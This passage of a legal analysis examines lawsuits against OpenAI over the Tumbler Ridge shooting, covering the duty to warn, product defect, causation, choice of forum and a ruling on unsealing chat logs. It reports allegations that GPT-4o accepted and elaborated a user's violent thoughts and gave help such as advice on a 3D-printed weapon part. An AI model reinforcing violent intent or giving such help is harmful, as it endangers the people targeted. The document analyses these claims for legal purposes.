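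The leading case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, decided he was rational and let him go. The psychologist's superior then told staff to take no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

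In 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled that her parents could sue the therapists. As Cheon and colleagues summarize the rule, a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that might mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else. The court decided only that the parents' allegations, if true, amounted to a valid claim, not that the therapists had been negligent. If Judge Corley reaches this question, she would likewise decide only whether the allegations before her, if true, amount to a valid claim.

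As in *Tarasoff*, the plaintiffs describe trained staff who recognized a danger, in June 2025, and superiors who stopped them from acting on it. But the law since *Tarasoff* has mostly moved in OpenAI's favour, because California's courts and lawmakers have required an identifiable victim.

In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, without saying which one. He killed a boy within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone because there was no particular person to warn. State lawmakers later wrote a similar limit into section 43.92 of the Civil Code, which makes a therapist liable for failing to protect people from a patient only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

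Nobody has shown that Van Rootselaar's June messages identified a potential victim. The reported mention of a real mall would not clearly help the claim, because the people she killed were not those who might have been at the mall. A court that accepted the claim anyway might be requiring more of a software company than California requires of a psychotherapist, who has training and a professional duty and sees the patient in person.

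The plaintiffs can reply that a warning to the police does not need a named victim. In *Thompson*, the only useful warning would have had to go to a whole neighbourhood, whereas OpenAI could have called the RCMP and given them a suspect. The plaintiffs can also argue that OpenAI had a closer connection to the user than an ordinary seller has to a customer, because it read her messages, judged them and closed her account.

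Cheon and colleagues describe a proposal by Lior (2026) to give AI companies a narrow duty to protect or warn, modelled on *Tarasoff*. Courts would decide case by case whether the duty arises. One sensible version would apply only after someone at the company had read the messages and found the threat credible. OpenAI would have owed that duty if the plaintiffs' account of June 2025 is right, but probably not if its staff saw no credible and imminent planning, as the company says.

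A duty like that would avoid making companies responsible for every violent sentence among billions of messages. But reviewers would have little guidance until courts had decided several cases, and in the meantime a cautious company might report far too many people. It would also expose companies that employ reviewers to liability that companies without reviewers would avoid.

### ChatGPT as a defective product or an accomplice

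The product claim avoids much of this argument. California law holds a manufacturer responsible for injuries from a defective product even if the company took reasonable care, and bystanders can sue as well as customers. A design can be defective because the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or because its risks outweigh its benefits.

Gebala's complaint alleges that GPT-4o, the AI model behind ChatGPT in early 2025, was defective because it "was built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts", according to Michigan Public (2026). On this view, OpenAI chose to make the chatbot agreeable and could instead have designed it to interrupt such conversations and send people to real help.

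OpenAI could object that ChatGPT is a service, or that its output is words, and product liability has traditionally covered neither. In 1991 the federal appeals court for the western states held that the ideas in a book are not a product, ruling against two people who became critically ill after picking mushrooms with the help of a published guide. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a chatbot app proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a 14-year-old's suicide. She allowed them to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The complaint's emphasis on how OpenAI built GPT-4o fits that distinction well.

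The claim about GPT-4o fits the reported facts less well. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, though paying users could soon choose GPT-4o again. The best-known exchange, about the 3D-printed weapon part, took place in September. The plaintiffs may therefore have to show which model was answering Van Rootselaar, or that GPT-5 had the same fault.

Aiding and abetting is harder to prove because it generally requires that the defendant knew about the wrongdoing and substantially helped it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case under a federal terrorism law, the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by letting the group use their services and failing to remove it. The plaintiffs can argue that their case is different because ChatGPT wrote answers for the shooter, while the social media companies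 only carried other people's posts.

But the two halves of the claim rest on different ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's staff knew about the violent messages on the first account, and most of the reported help came on the second, which the company says it had missed. To connect the knowledge to the help, the plaintiffs would need evidence that ChatGPT gave real help before the ban, or that somebody at OpenAI knew about the second account. They might argue instead that the company should be held responsible for information its software received, even if no employee saw it, but a court would set a new precedent if it agreed.

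The plaintiffs' law firm Hagens Berman brought a related case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, over the murder-suicide of a mother and son. The firm lists it as one in which the judge denied a motion to dismiss "in full or in part". That judge, William Orrick, sits in the same court as Corley. His ruling does not bind her, and the firm's listing does not show which claims survived, so the ruling is only mildly encouraging for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs.

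### Did OpenAI's failure to act cause the deaths?

Even if OpenAI had a duty to call the police, the plaintiffs must show that its failure to call made a difference, and the usual civil standard is that this is more likely than not. If a jury thought a referral would have had a 30% chance of preventing the attack, the plaintiffs would ordinarily lose this part of the case, although many people would consider a 30% chance of saving eight lives reason enough to call the police.

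British Columbia has to prove more than its plausible allegation that one call "could have prevented the tragedy." It would need evidence of what the RCMP would probably have done with the report, and of whether that would have kept guns away from Van Rootselaar eight months later.

OpenAI can also argue that the shooter chose to kill, and that a deliberate crime breaks the causal link between an earlier mistake and the harm. But courts generally do not let a defendant escape liability because of a crime that the defendant had a duty to guard against. The duty in *Tarasoff* would be meaningless if the patient's decision to kill always excused the therapist. So if the plaintiffs win the argument about duty, they will have largely answered this defence too.

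The eight-month gap is a bigger difficulty for the plaintiffs. No rule sets a fixed period after which a failure to warn can no longer count as a cause, but a longer gap gives other causes more time to intervene. In that time Van Rootselaar made a new account, someone allegedly returned guns to the home, and, if prosecutors are right, Bryant helped her plan.

A jury could also divide the blame. For losses such as pain and suffering, California makes each defendant pay only its own percentage, so if a jury put 20% of the fault on OpenAI, the company would owe 20% of those damages. OpenAI would still be liable for all of the financial losses, such as medical care. British Columbia law would be better for the plaintiffs on this point, because it generally makes each wrongdoer liable to a blameless victim for the full amount.

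The product claim depends on whether ChatGPT's answers helped Van Rootselaar carry out the attack or made her more likely to attempt it, not on what the police would have done. The chat logs could be decisive for this claim, while the most important evidence on the failure to warn is probably in RCMP files and the memories of officers in Tumbler Ridge.

### California or British Columbia

That evidence is central to OpenAI's request to dismiss the cases. In a motion reported on September 2, the company argued that the victims, police, mental health providers, school officials and much of the evidence about causation are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot summon them (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). By September 18 it had filed dozens of motions. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel,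 2026) quotes the company's argument that British Columbia's courts and jurors are "best suited" to questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun rules and schools.

American judges can dismiss a case on this ground even when they have the power to hear it. They ask whether the other country's courts offer an adequate remedy, then weigh the convenience of the parties and the public interest of each place. They almost always find that Canadian courts do offer an adequate remedy. They also give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court than to an American plaintiff's, so OpenAI's request could plausibly succeed.

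Its weak point is that OpenAI is asking to leave its home court. When reporters asked why the province had sued there, Sharma said the decision not to report Van Rootselaar happened in the United States. The employees who read the messages, the leaders who allegedly overruled them and the engineers who designed ChatGPT probably work mostly in or near San Francisco.

The province's suit also weakens OpenAI's argument that the public interest is against a trial in California. The company told the court that "unique British Columbian interests" outweigh California's general interest in the case. Nineteen days after that argument became public, British Columbia's government sued in California.

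Wherever the trial took place, some evidence would have to come from the other country. A California judge can ask Canadian courts to help obtain testimony from police and doctors, and American courts can order people in California to give evidence for a case in Canada. Both processes are slower than an ordinary subpoena. The better location depends partly on whether the parties disagree more about what OpenAI knew or about what the police would have done.

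Damages probably matter to both sides as much as witnesses do. The Supreme Court of Canada capped awards for pain and suffering in 1978, and the cap is now a little under C$500,000. British Columbia does not compensate parents for grief over a child's death, and the losses it does recognize are often small when the victim was a child. California does not compensate grief itself either, but it allows damages for the loss of a child's love and companionship, and it has no general cap. Less generous foreign law is not normally a reason for an American judge to keep a case.

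Even if the cases stayed in California, California law might not apply to every issue. Corley would compare California and Canadian law on each disputed issue and consider which government had more at stake. She might use California law to decide whether ChatGPT's design was defective and Canadian law to decide what damages a grieving family could recover.

The plaintiffs would not easily establish under Canadian law that OpenAI owed them a duty of care. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty of care to people injured by a guest who drove home drunk. But the court left room for a duty where a business has taken on responsibilities to the public. The plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI took on such responsibilities when it promised to look for users who were planning to hurt others.

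Less is public about OpenAI's arguments on the merits. McIntyre's November report on the request to dismiss all 41 suits mentioned OpenAI's position that the threat had not met the company's threshold for telling police. That might persuade a jury that staff behaved reasonably, but it is a poor reason to dismiss a case early, because at that stage the judge takes as true the plaintiffs' allegation that the reviewers thought otherwise. Rice Parsons Leoni & Elliott declined to comment on the September motions, and press coverage has not included the firm's written response to the forum argument.

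No ruling on the motions is known as of early December. Corley may decide the location question first. If she agrees with OpenAI on it, she would not have to decide whether the company owed anyone a duty. The plaintiffs could then sue again in British Columbia, where the usual two-year time limit would not run out before February 2028.

### The December 3 ruling on the chat logs

OpenAI and Altman wanted to keep all of the chat logs secret, but on December 3 Corley ordered most of them to be released on December 8. American courts presume that the public can see what parties file, and The Canadian Press reports that she found the defendants had not given specific, compelling reasons to override that presumption.

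OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation and British Columbia's privacy law to justify sealing the logs. Corley answered that the RCMP had not asked her to seal anything and that the province opposed sealing. She called the reference to provincial privacy law "vague" and noted that more than a month had passed without anyone in British Columbia claiming a privacy interest. The province had good reason to want the logs public, because OpenAI had earlier refused its request for them.

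The judge allowed only redactions that the plaintiffs had requested, covering "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives and other weapons. The parties have 14 days to agree on a narrow proposal for those conversations. She refused the plaintiffs' request to hide possible sexual content involving a minor, because the cases partly concern ChatGPT's replies to a troubled user who described herself as a minor.

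OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, the privacy law for email and messaging providers. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The finding could affect every chatbot user.

If the Act covers a chatbot, its maker generally can't hand over users' conversations unless an exception applies, and police normally need a warrant to demand them. People in private disputes can't use a subpoena to get them from the company either. A husband in a divorce, for example, would have to seek his wife's chats from her rather than from OpenAI.

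Without the Act, users would depend on other protections. The US Constitution limits government searches and might still require a warrant, but it does not restrict a private company or a private opponent in a lawsuit. State privacy laws vary, and a company can rewrite its privacy policy. OpenAI could also report users to police more freely, because it would no longer need the Act's emergency exception to do so.

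It is hard to say whether the Act should apply to ChatGPT, because Congress wrote it in 1986. It covers services that let people send messages to one another and services that store or process data for the public. ChatGPT fits the second description better. But the Act protects stored data only if the provider is not authorized to look at the contents for purposes other than storing or processing them. A company that reads conversations for safety, or uses them to train its models, may not meet that condition. Cheon and colleagues left the question open in October, using the Act only as a comparison.

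Corley's ruling did not settle the question either. She held that OpenAI had failed to make its case in a dispute about sealing documents, and a better argument might succeed before her or another judge. Other trial judges do not have to follow her. But private parties were already obtaining chats through the courts before she ruled. In January 2026, a federal judge hearing copyright suits against OpenAI ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million anonymized conversations, according to Edelson PC.
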